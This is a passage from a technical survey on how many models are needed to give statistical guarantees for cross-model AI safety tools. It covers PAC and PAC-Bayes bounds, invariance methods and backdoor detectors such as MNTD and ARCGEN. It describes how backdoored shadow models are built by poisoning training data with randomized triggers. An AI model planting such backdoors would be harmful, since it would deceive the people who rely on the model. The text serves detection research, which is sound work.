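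*PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* controls all three levels: the error within a task, the share of tasks where the error is too high, and the confidence that the calibration tasks were not misleading. Two of its experiments used 500 calibration tasks and one used 250. They needed more than 19 or 59 tasks because the confidence level was 99.999% and the method splits its 10% allowance for bad tasks into two 5% halves. With those settings, the zero-failure formula gives a minimum of 225 tasks.

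The same experiments also tested ignoring the groups and pooling 2,500 examples from each of 500 tasks. Even with 1.25 million calibration examples, the resulting prediction sets missed the error target on too many new tasks. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method of Lee and colleagues to cases where a few observations from the new group are available.

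Using more prompts per model measures each model's error more accurately, but it soon adds little to the precision of the average across models. Suppose a probe's error averages 10% and varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 60 models and 100 answers from each, the standard error of the average is 1.34 points. Collecting 10,000 answers from each model lowers it only to 1.29, while doubling the number of models, still with 100 answers each, lowers it to 0.95.

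The AMS results have the same two layers. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs for each concept and found that 26 of the 42 separation scores (three for each model) had intervals that crossed the 3.5 cut-off. More prompt pairs would narrow those intervals, but the accuracy figure would still come from 14 models.

Repeated attempts at a single task also can't stand in for independent trials, but *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that AI developers report counts of them. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) handles the distinction well in a test of an AI evaluation method. It found no false detections in 20 physical components or in 54 finer subdivisions of them. Counting the 54 subdivisions would have given an upper bound of 5.4% on the false detection rate, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and reports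 13.9%.

### Testing again on the same models

All of these bounds assume that the test results had no influence on the tool. Suppose the detector gets 57 of the 60 test models right. The laboratory studies the three failures, adjusts the detector, and gets 60 out of 60 when it tests the same models again. The laboratory can't claim the 4.9% bound, because the test results shaped the detector. In the extreme case, the adjustment might only teach the detector to recognize those three models, leaving the failure rate on new models unchanged.

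This can happen without anyone studying the failures. If 20 versions of a detector each have a 5% failure rate and make unrelated errors, each has a 4.6% chance of passing all 60 tests, and there is a 61% chance that at least one passes. If the laboratory writes down the 20 versions before testing, it can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the number of test models it needs from 59 to 117.

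The correction no longer works if each version depends on detailed results from the previous test. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) explains that the safe alternative is a new test set for every version, which requires a lot of data. For 20 versions, that would mean 20 sets of 117 models, or 2,340 in total. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a method that needs less data because it limits what the developer can learn from each use of the test set.

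Some evidence from image benchmarks suggests that people worry too much about reusing test sets, but it is only weakly reassuring for cross-model tools, which are tested on far fewer examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses studies that built new test sets for popular image benchmarks after years of heavy reuse. Scores generally dropped on the new sets, but newer and better models kept their lead, and the researchers found little or no overfitting from reuse. The test set of ImageNet, the best-known of these benchmarks, has 50,000 pictures, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). At 90% accuracy, chance moves a score on 50,000 pictures by about 0.13 percentage points and a score on 60 models by about 3.9, so a developer who keeps whichever version scores best on 60 models will often be choosing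 the luckiest one.

As a practical compromise, someone else can hold the test models and report only "passed all" or "did not pass", ending the testing at the first pass. Until then the developer gets the same answer every time, so the results can't influence the next version, and dividing δ by the number of attempts works again. The laboratory's 60 models would then allow 27 attempts to show a failure rate below 10%, but only one to show a rate below 5%.

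## How many training models are enough when models are drawn at random

A detector that passes 60 fresh test models has a failure rate of at most 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Passing the 60 models that the laboratory fitted it on proves much less, because the laboratory chose it over other possible detectors for doing well on those models.

### Choosing from a list

Choosing the best of many detectors carries the same risk as testing many versions on the same models, usually with far more candidates. Suppose the laboratory listed 1,000 detectors before looking at any models, and each fails on 10% of the models from P. If their errors are unrelated, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes all 60 training models by luck, and the laboratory will pick one that passes.

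To prevent this, the laboratory needs so many training models that no bad candidate is likely to pass them all. Call the list H and its length |H|. A candidate with a failure rate above γ passes n random models with probability at most (1 − γ)^n, which is less than e^(−γn). The probability that at least one bad candidate passes is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is at most |H|e^(−γn). (Adding up probabilities like this is called a union bound.) That is below δ when

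n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / γ.

With 1,000 candidates, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 6.9 + 3.0 = 9.9, so the laboratory needs about 100 models. With only 60, it can only claim a failure rate of at most 9.9/60, or about 17%. For a single fixed tool, ln|H| is zero and the formula again gives 3/γ, the number of models needed to test a finished tool.

The number of training models needed grows slowly with the length of the candidate list. Each doubling of the list adds ln 2/γ models, or about seven at γ = 0.1, and a million candidates need only 169 models. Still, 60 models can support a claim of 10% only if the list has 20 candidates or fewer.

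The formula applies when the chosen candidate gets every training model right. If the best of the 1,000 gets 57 of the 60 right, a similar calculation gives a bound of about 27%.

It also requires the laboratory to know each candidate's error on each training model. That is easy for a backdoor detector, which is either right or wrong about each model. For a probe, the laboratory has to estimate the error from a sample of answers, and the estimates have to be accurate for all the training models at once. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) handles this by dividing the permitted probability of a bad estimate equally among the training domains, and the number of answers needed from each domain then grows slowly with the number of domains. Knowing one probe's error to within 5 percentage points, at 97.5% confidence, takes about 880 answers if there is one model and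 about 1,700 from each if there are 60. With 1,000 candidate probes and 60 models, it takes about 3,100 from each model. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives conditions under which the data needed per domain falls as the number of domains rises, though never below a fixed minimum.

### Patterns of success and failure

Most tools are chosen from infinitely many candidates, because a probe's weights, for example, can take any value. The formula therefore doesn't work as it stands. But two probes whose weights differ only in the tenth decimal place will almost always work and fail on the same models, so we can count the different patterns of success and failure the candidates can produce instead of the candidates themselves. Dwork and colleagues measure this with the domain shattering dimension, d.

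A candidate works on a model if its error there is below τ − α, where τ is the tolerance and α is a margin, and it fails if its error is above τ. An error between the two counts as neither. The candidates shatter a set of models if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups (either of which may be empty), some candidate works on every model in the first group and fails on every model in the second. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the candidates can shatter.

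Take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so that a probe works below 0.2 and fails above 0.3. Here are four invented probes and their errors on two models:

| Probe | Error on model A | Error on model B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | Works on both |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Works on A only |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Works on B only |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | Fails on both |

All four patterns occur, so these probes shatter the pair. A developer who learns that a probe works on A still can't tell whether it works on B, because both outcomes are possible. If probe 3 had an error of 0.25 on model B, that error would fall inside the margin, no probe would work on B only, and the probes would not shatter the pair.

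Adding a model C doubles the number of patterns to eight, so four probes can't shatter three models. In general, shattering d models takes at least 2^d candidates, so a list of 1,000 candidates can shatter at most nine models.

An infinite set of candidate probes can still have a small dimension. For example, each probe might work on every model up to a certain size and fail on every larger one, with only that size differing between probes. No probe would then work on a larger model and fail on a smaller one, so no pair of models would have all four patterns of success and failure, and d would be 1 however many probes and models there were.

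### Choosing the tool with the best worst case

Dwork and colleagues use the min-max rule, which chooses the candidate whose worst error on any training model is lowest. Collecting more models doesn't fix the alternative, pooled training. In their earlier example, a steady probe has an error of 0.3 on every model, while an uneven one has an error of 0 on half the models and 0.5 on the rest. Pooled training picks the uneven probe half the time with five training models, 92% of the time with 60, and almost always with 600, because the uneven probe has the lower average error. The min-max rule picks it only if all the training models come from the half where its error is 0. The chance of that is 3% with five models and negligible with 60.

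The theorem about this rule assumes that some candidate does well on essentially every model from P. More exactly, its error must be at most τ − α − 2ε, where ε is the accuracy with which the developer has measured the errors. With τ = 0.3, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, some candidate must have an error of 0.16 or less everywhere. The developer doesn't have to know which one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the min-max choice has a failure rate of at most the order of

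(d log²n + log(1/δ)) / n.

This is the formula for the list, solved for γ, with d log²n in place of ln|H|.

The proof starts with the training models, where the good candidate's measured errors are all below τ − α − ε. The min-max choice has a worst measured error no higher than the good candidate's, so its true error is below τ − α on every training model, which means the chosen tool works on all n.

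A candidate may work on all n training models but fail on more than a share γ of P. To show that this is unlikely, Dwork and colleagues imagine a second batch of n models. Such a candidate would fail on more than γn/2 models in the second batch at least half the time. It is therefore enough to show that a candidate is unlikely to work on every model in the first batch and fail on more than γn/2 in the second.

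All 2n models come from the same distribution, so shuffling them and splitting them at random into two batches of n doesn't change the probabilities. For any one pattern of success and failure with more than γn/2 failures among the 2n models, the chance that every failure lands in the imaginary batch is at most (1 − γ/4)^n.

With only 2n models, the number of patterns is finite, so the union bound works again. When d is small, the number is also far below the 2^(2n) conceivable patterns. If every candidate either works or fails on each model, a classic result limits the number of patterns to (2en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. For n = 60 and d = 1, this limit is 326, compared with 2^120 conceivable patterns. The margin makes counting harder because some candidates neither work nor fail on some models. Dwork and colleagues use a weaker limit for that case, roughly (2n)^(d log 2n), which is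 why the final bound contains log²n instead of log n.

The rule doesn't use τ or α, so a developer can apply it once and then check what the theorem implies at several tolerances. Raising τ and α together makes d smaller or leaves it unchanged. A smaller d improves the bound on the failure rate, but raising the tolerances also lowers the standard for success.

One weakness of the rule is that it depends heavily on the worst case. If one of the 60 training models has the wrong label, or is so strange that every candidate does equally badly on it, all the candidates have the same worst error and the rule cannot choose between them. The theorem excludes this by assuming that a good candidate exists. For a backdoor detector, which is either right or wrong about each model, this assumption means some candidate classifies essentially every model from P correctly.

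### Why some tools need many models

In general, no rule can do much better than min-max. Dwork and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a failure rate below order (d + log(1/δ))/n, which matches the upper bound except for the factor of log²n.

The lower bound can't hold for every family of models, because for some families the developer needs no training models at all, even though d is large. For example, if each model's inputs look different from every other model's, one candidate may be best on all of them, and a developer who knows the family can use that candidate without any training models.

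Dwork and colleagues therefore extend the family by adding a twin for each of d models that the candidates shatter. Adding the twins doesn't change d. The twin's data are mostly easy examples that every candidate gets right, but a fixed share comes from the original model with the labels reversed. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, this share is 2/7, and any tool then has an error of at least 0.22 on either the original or its twin.

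A coin toss for each of the d pairs then decides whether P contains the original or the twin. P produces one of these d models with total probability 4γ, and otherwise an easy model on which no candidate fails. If the developer hasn't seen a model from some pair, the training data don't show how its coin landed, so any tool has at least an even chance of failing on that pair's model. To keep the failure rate down to γ, the developer has to see models from about half the pairs, but most training models are easy ones that give no information about the coin tosses. The developer therefore needs n ≥ d/(16γ) training models. At γ = 0.1, 60 training models are too few in the worst case once d is above 96.

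The two results also differ slightly in the error they allow. In this example, the lower bound applies to developers who want an error below 0.22, while the upper bound is for a tolerance of 0.3.

### What makes d large or small

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. It is the largest number of individual examples that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, it is 4,097. Dwork and colleagues prove that d is at most of order VC · log(1/α). Therefore, any set of classifiers that can learn one domain from a finite amount of data can also learn to generalize across domains from a finite number of them.

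The factor log(1/α) is necessary. Rules that answer "yes" when a single number reaches some cut-off have a VC dimension of only 1, but Dwork and colleagues construct domains on which the error of these rules crosses the tolerance many times as the cut-off rises. With a small margin, even tiny crossings count, so the rules shatter four domains at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001.

For real tools, d could be far below the VC dimension if the models resemble each other. Dwork and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest difference between a candidate's errors on the two, counting only candidates with an error of at most τ on at least one of them. Suppose every model that P can produce is within α/2 of one reference model. A candidate that works on model A has an error below τ − α there, so its error is below τ − α/2 on the reference model and below τ on any other model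 B. No candidate can therefore work on A and fail on B, so d is at most 1 and a single training model is enough.

If every model in P is within α/2 of at least one of k reference models, then d is at most k. This is encouraging for the laboratory if its families are tight clusters. If P contains six families, and every relevant candidate gives nearly the same result on all the models in a family, then d is at most six, whether each family has ten members or 10,000. But k has to count the families that P can produce but the laboratory hasn't seen.

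The distance is also hard to keep small, because it is the largest difference over many candidates. Two fine-tunes of one base model might look alike to a detector that reads a few summary statistics of the weights, but quite different to one that reads every weight. Dwork and colleagues give one case where the distance is easy to limit. Suppose each input has the same correct label in every domain, and only the mix of inputs varies. If every input's frequency in each domain is between 10% below and about 11% above its frequency in some baseline mix, the distance between any two domains is at most 0.07 at a tolerance of 0.3. A margin of 0.15 would then be enough to make d equal to 1.

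### What the theorem gives a laboratory with 60 models

Dwork and colleagues give their upper bound only up to an unstated constant, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for n = 60. For a tool that is either right or wrong about each model, we can follow their proof with the smaller pattern count and keep the constants. With 60 training models and d = 1, the failure rate is at most 58% at 95% confidence. For d = 3, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% takes about 1,040 training models. The lower-bound argument, which applies to a somewhat different family of models, implies only that at least five are necessary. The number a particular tool needs could be anywhere between five and about 1,040.

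A laboratory also doesn't know its d. Dwork and colleagues write that d, like the VC dimension, is generally hard to compute, and they leave methods for estimating it to future work. The laboratory could train many versions of its detector and look for sets of models that those versions shatter, but this would only give a lower bound on d. A collection of 1,000 versions can shatter at most nine models.

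Counting the possible settings of the tool's weights avoids the need for d, but the simplest way of counting gives a bound too loose to be useful. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) describes this method, which stores every weight as a 32-bit number. A tool with a million weights then has 2^(32 million) possible settings, and ln|H| is about 22 million. With 60 training models, the upper bound on the failure rate is 37 million percent. Lowering it to 10% would take 222 million training models, about 80 times the number of public models that Wu and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

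A bound above 100% is called vacuous, because no failure rate can be higher than that. A vacuous bound gives the developer no guarantee from the training data, but it isn't evidence that the tool will fail. The union bound treats every setting of the weights as a separate chance to be fooled, including enormous numbers of settings that training would never reach. Large neural networks routinely do well on new data even though bounds of this kind are vacuous for them.

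### Small tools

The counting bound does work for tools that take few bits to describe. Some TrojAI detectors work from summary statistics of a model's weights. A very simple version might choose one of 50 statistics, one of 100 cut-offs, and whether to flag models above or below the cut-off, which makes 10,000 candidate detectors. If one of them gets every training model right, 123 training models guarantee a failure rate of at most 10%, and 60 guarantee at most about 20%. But there may be no detector this simple that gets every training model right.

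Sixty models can guarantee a failure rate of at most 50% only if the tool fits into 38 bits, which is hardly more than one ordinary weight. However, a large network can have a short description. Zakerinia and colleagues train only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into all the network's weights. With 200 trained numbers per task, an image classifier with 5.5 million weights reached 90% of its usual accuracy on small photograph-sorting tasks. When part of what was learned was shared across 30 tasks, 27 numbers per task were enough. In another experiment, 300 trained numbers took up 1,124 bits, or less than four bits each.

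A safety tool with ten trained numbers of four bits each could be described in 40 bits if the laboratory fixed the random matrix and the code in advance. It would need about 310 training models for a guarantee of 10%, and with 60 the guarantee would be 51%. It would take experiments to find out whether a tool that small can detect anything useful.

Zakerinia and colleagues also calculate numerical guarantees, which is rare for deep networks. For the 30 photograph tasks, their method guarantees an average error of at most 28%, compared with 66% when each task is learned separately. This guarantee covers only new photographs from the same 30 tasks. The equivalent for the laboratory would be a guarantee about new answers from its 60 training models, which would not cover a 61st model. Zakerinia and colleagues describe the earlier bounds for future tasks as either impossible to compute or "vacuous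 by several orders of magnitude" for deep networks.

### Weighting the candidates instead of counting them

For a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the developer spreads a total weight of 1 over the candidates before seeing any training models. This distribution, called the prior, can favour simple tools or tools close to an existing one. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, and each use of the tool applies a candidate drawn at random from it. The bound requires more training models as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the posterior grows. This divergence measures how far the weight has moved. If the prior is spread evenly over 1,000 candidates and the posterior puts all its weight on one, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, the same as the term for 1,000 candidates in the list formula. If the posterior stays spread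 over many candidates that all do well, the divergence is smaller and fewer training models are needed.

In a standard version of the bound, a tool that makes no errors on n training models has a failure rate of at most

1 − exp(−(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / n).

With 60 models and 95% confidence, the bound is 9% when KL is 0, 23% when it is 10, and 83% when it is 100. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 54, 154 and about 1,020 models respectively. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a tool with many weights can still have a useful guarantee if training moves it only a little from the prior.

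Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this kind of bound to robots, and their problem is very close to that of a cross-model tool. A control policy learns from a set of environments drawn at random and then has to work in a new one without any further training. With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, they could guarantee that a simulated ground vehicle would get through a new course without a collision 87.9% of the time on average. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed rate of successful grasps was 70.6%. They also flew a real drone with a guarantee of 88.6%, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. (That agrees with the guarantee but hardly tests it, since the exact 95% interval for 18 out of 20 is 68% to 99%.)

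These guarantees are nonvacuous and cover new environments. But a simulator can easily produce 1,000 obstacle courses, while 1,000 trained models with known backdoors would be several times the number in any of the seven TrojAI rounds.

### Bounds for learners that keep learning

Most PAC-Bayes work on new tasks is about meta-learning, in which the learner also gets some labelled data from each new task. The prior carries over from old tasks to new ones. In *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013), the learner therefore starts with a distribution over priors, called a hyperprior, and uses the training tasks to update it to a hyperposterior.

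Their bound has two separate penalties, one that shrinks as the number of tasks n grows and one that shrinks as the amount of data per task grows. As in Baxter's theorem, extra data per task can't make up for too few tasks, or extra tasks for too little data per task. Even with unlimited data per task, the full penalty for having seen only n tasks remains.

Later papers reduced the penalty for having few tasks. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, replaced a term proportional to the KL divergence with one that grows like its square root. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025), in *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes*, proved a bound whose penalties shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n when the training errors are small. The table shows what the three formulas give for 60 tasks in the best possible case,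 with unlimited data per task and no training errors, at 95% confidence:

| KL from hyperprior to hyperposterior | Pentina and Lampert | Amit and Meir | Zakerinia and Lampert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 26% | 10% |
| 10 | Over 100% | 39% | 24% |
| 100 | Over 100% | 96% | 83% |

So twelve years of theory have made a real difference at this scale, but only for learners with a small KL divergence. Zakerinia and Lampert's own numerical results are again for tasks already seen. In one example, their error bound is 27%, where the older type of bound gave 31%.

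*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that takes a new task's data as input and outputs the weights of a predictor for that task. The data pass through a narrow bottleneck, and each predictor's guarantee depends on how much information gets through. This method again requires data from the new task.

A bound can be too loose to serve as a guarantee and still be useful in training, where it acts as a penalty on complicated solutions. Amit and Meir trained on five versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the labels shuffled differently. By minimizing their own bound, they reached an error of 0.9% on new versions, compared with 2.3% or more for networks that learned each new version from scratch. With only five tasks, however, the term for the number of tasks alone adds at least 81 percentage points to the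 bound at 95% confidence. When they minimized Pentina and Lampert's bound instead, the error was 83%, because its penalties were large enough to outweigh the data. After training on only one or two versions, the learner did worse on new ones than if it had started from scratch. The earlier tasks began to help once there were three.

Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, found a similar benefit in a letter-recognition test with 30 training tasks. Their method, which also comes from minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, got 88.5% of answers right on new tasks. A comparable network without meta-learning got 79.5%, and MAML, a popular meta-learning method that has no such penalty, got 69.3%. In two simulated settings, a method without the penalty overfitted to its training tasks, especially when there were fewer than 100, while theirs hardly did. Sixty models is in the range where this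 kind of penalty seems to help most, even though the bound behind it may guarantee nothing.

### Whether to hold models back for testing

The laboratory could fit the detector on all 120 of its models and rely on a training bound. If it finds one among 1,000 candidates that gets all 120 right, the list formula gives a failure rate of at most 8.3%. If it instead fits on 60 models and the chosen detector gets the other 60 right, the bound is 4.9%, even with a billion candidates or a network with a million weights. At 95% confidence, fitting on all 120 gives the better guarantee only if the list has fewer than 20 candidates.

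For nearly any realistic tool, therefore, the laboratory should base its guarantee on the held-out models. The number of training models still matters, because a detector fitted on too few will probably fail the test, and the laboratory will then need new test models for the improved version.

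## Looking for features that hold across architectures

The bound of Dwork and colleagues holds for any set of candidate tools, whatever signals they use. A developer may need fewer training models after ruling out candidates that rely on the wrong kind of signal. The usual approach is to look for invariance, which means using only signals that predict the label in the same way on every training model. A signal that separates clean from backdoored models equally well in a dozen architectures probably comes from the backdoors. The tool should ignore a signal that is strong in one architecture and weak in another.

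Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but then it fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Developers normally shuffle the two collections together, which destroys this information.

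Arjovsky and colleagues call each source of data an environment. For a probe, each training model is an environment, and for a backdoor detector, each architecture is one.

### The objective and its first count

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a tool into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

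minimize Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimize R^e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every e.

The second half is the invariance condition. If a developer froze the features and refitted the classifier on any single environment, the best classifier would have to be w.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity Y that depends on X₁ and in turn affects X₂. In an environment where the noise variance is 10, the best prediction of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91. In one where the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. No single pair of weights is best in both environments, so the condition rules out predicting Y from both variables in this way. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, so it meets the condition.

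The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. The penalty is positive whenever scaling all the tool's outputs slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. A number λ sets the penalty's weight in the total loss.

For linear tools, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments carries over to all environments if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the number the representation keeps. With d = 20 and r = 10, that makes 12. They call this result pessimistic. Their simulations had 20 input dimensions, ten of them reliable, and only three environments, one of which they also used to choose λ. IRM still recovered the right weights more accurately than plain training in all eight versions of the test.

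### An example with two spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a simpler and stricter count. Suppose a probe reads three numbers from a model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct (y = 1) or wrong (y = −1). Each number equals y times some strength, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One number is reliable and has a strength of 1 on every model. The other two are spurious, so their strengths vary:

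| Model | First spurious number | Second spurious number | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Neither spurious number is invariant, but their sum has the same strength on A and B. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same on both, so a probe that uses that weight meets the invariance condition if A and B are the only training models. IRM will choose this probe because it classifies 99% of answers correctly on A and B, while a probe that uses only the reliable number gets 84%. Plain training on A and B would produce the same probe. It gets only 67% right on C, and 7% on a model with A's spurious strengths reversed.

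Adding C to the training set fixes this. The sum is useless on C, and no other weighting of the two spurious numbers is equally strong on all three models, so IRM drops both. The probe then gets 84% right on every model, including the reversed one. But its accuracy on A and B falls by 15 percentage points, which is a poor tradeoff if most future models resemble them.

Two spurious features therefore require three training models. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, linear IRM is guaranteed to find the reliable tool only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, some tool that uses spurious features meets IRM's condition and has a lower training error. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations, 4,000 of them spurious, would need 4,001 training models. A laboratory with six model families, each counted as one environment, could eliminate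 at most five spurious dimensions.

For nonlinear tools, even many training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a tool that matches the ideal one near the training environments and behaves like a plainly trained one everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, yet its error can reach about 97.5% on a distant environment where the spurious signals are reversed. This proves that a very bad tool can score well on the objective, but not that training would produce one.

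### Reducing the count to a logarithm

IRM compares only how strongly features predict the label on average. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) use more information from each environment by also comparing covariances, which describe how much features vary and how they vary together. They assume that, for a given label, the reliable features have the same averages and covariances in every environment, and that the covariances of the spurious features contain random variation that differs between environments.

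The algorithm splits the training environments into small groups. It finds the largest set of directions in feature space whose covariances match across the first group, discards the rest, and repeats the search on the remaining directions with a new group. A spurious combination, like the sum in the example above, may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in environments that weren't used to select it.

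Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, with high probability. Removing 4,000 of them takes about 12 rounds, and removing 8,000 takes one more. The theorem doesn't fix how many environments each round needs, so it gives a rate of growth but no usable total. It also doesn't reduce the number of environments in the smallest cases, since the proof uses three to remove the last two spurious dimensions, the same number as IRM.

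Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three reliable features, 32 spurious ones and between three and 15 environments. With the same number of training environments, it was more accurate on the test environments than IRM or plain training. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about random covariances. Chen and colleagues mention another algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under the same assumption, but they call it "extremely brittle" and don't recommend it. Developers who copy each other's training recipes may produce models whose spurious signals vary together, in which case the logarithmic count would no longer apply.

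### Plain training keeps up

Special methods for domain generalization have a poor record against plain training on pooled data, also known as empirical risk minimization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. When they implemented plain training carefully, it matched the best special methods. In the scores Eastwood and colleagues list for five of the photograph datasets, plain training averages 63.3%, IRM 61.6% and GroupDRO 60.9%. GroupDRO concentrates on the worst training domain, much as the min-max rule does.

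These datasets have only four or six domains each, which leaves three or five for training. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM could then remove at most two to four spurious dimensions, so its failure on these datasets is weak evidence of how it would perform with 60 training models.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even when it should have enough training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a test called Colored MNIST, in which the shape of a handwritten digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Its colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Colour is a single spurious feature, so two training environments should be enough. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) lists DomainBed scores in which IRM got 21.5% right in the test environment and plain training got 21.1%,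 whereas a rule based on shape would have scored 75%.

One likely difficulty is choosing λ. A developer who judges each setting on held-out pictures from the training environments will prefer the colour rule, which scores 85% there on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a way to make such choices. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes another explanation, that adding a penalty to the training loss can raise the error on the training domains. It therefore minimizes the penalty only among tools that already fit the training data as well as possible.

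Plain training is still hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its success "a persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which a better-tuned version, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz with focusing the field on rigorous evaluation. A new method for backdoor detection should therefore have to beat plain training on the same models.

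### Detectors that learn which inputs to use

Two backdoor detectors from 2019 are the natural baselines. Both feed a few inputs to a model and classify it as clean or backdoored from its outputs, without looking at its weights. They tune the inputs together with the classifier so that clean and backdoored models respond as differently as possible.

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, used up to ten such inputs, which look like coloured noise. They trained about 2,000 networks per dataset, half of them backdoored, and tested on triggers that the detector had not seen. The AUC was close to 1 on two simple datasets, 0.96 on traffic signs with one architecture and 0.94 on a harder set of photographs. Untuned random inputs gave an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61 on the traffic signs. The detector still worked on another type of architecture, with "some sensitivity loss".

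Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). For each task, they trained the detector on 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean models, called shadow models. For each backdoored model, a program randomly drew the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the label the trigger should produce, and the share of training data to poison (5% to 50%). On handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train, and the whole collection took about 14 hours.

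MNTD's average AUC was 0.97 across tasks with pictures, speech, electricity use and text. It also detected backdoors with trigger shapes outside its training distribution, such as an apple or a watermark, with AUCs from 0.89 to above 0.99. It could recognize new backdoors because it was trained on shadow models with many different ones. In these tests, however, the shadow models had the same architecture as the target models.

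Xu and colleagues tested new architectures separately, on networks that distinguish dogs from cats. They trained on five architectures and tested on the sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, but each score came from only 32 target models, so its standard error is about 0.07.

Yang and colleagues got MNTD's near-chance AUCs on traffic-sign classifiers, with three training architectures instead of five. On the same unseen architectures, Universal Litmus Patterns had AUCs of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.32. The 0.32 is worse than guessing and means the detector tended to rate clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Universal Litmus Patterns was already weak on two of its three training architectures, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.64, so mixing architectures at all seems to cause some of the trouble.

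### How ARCGEN removes the architecture

Different architectures give differently distributed outputs for the same inputs, and tuning the inputs can't fully remove this difference. Yang and colleagues' detector, ARCGEN, therefore adds two alignment layers between the target model's outputs and the classifier. These layers convert the outputs into features that are meant to reveal a backdoor but not the architecture.

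Two extra losses train the alignment layers and the inputs:

- The distribution-level loss uses an architecture discriminator, a small network that learns to identify the architecture from the features. Each training step improves the discriminator but changes the alignment layers in the opposite direction, so that its task becomes harder. If it can't tell the architectures apart, their features have similar distributions.
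- The sample-level loss relies on having the same backdoors in every training architecture. Every five passes through the training data, it pulls together the features of models that share a backdoor.

They also randomly set some of the training models' weights to zero, as a crude imitation of new architectures.

The discriminator compares the features of all models without separating clean models from backdoored ones. This makes sense in the experiment because every architecture contributes 256 clean and 256 backdoored models. If one architecture were mostly clean and another mostly backdoored, removing the differences between their features could also remove the evidence of backdoors. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

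The full evaluation covers 16,896 models. In the main experiments, the detectors train on a simple convolutional network (Simple CNN), SENet18 and ResNet18. This table compares the AUCs of MNTD and ARCGEN on the other architectures, for the patch backdoor:

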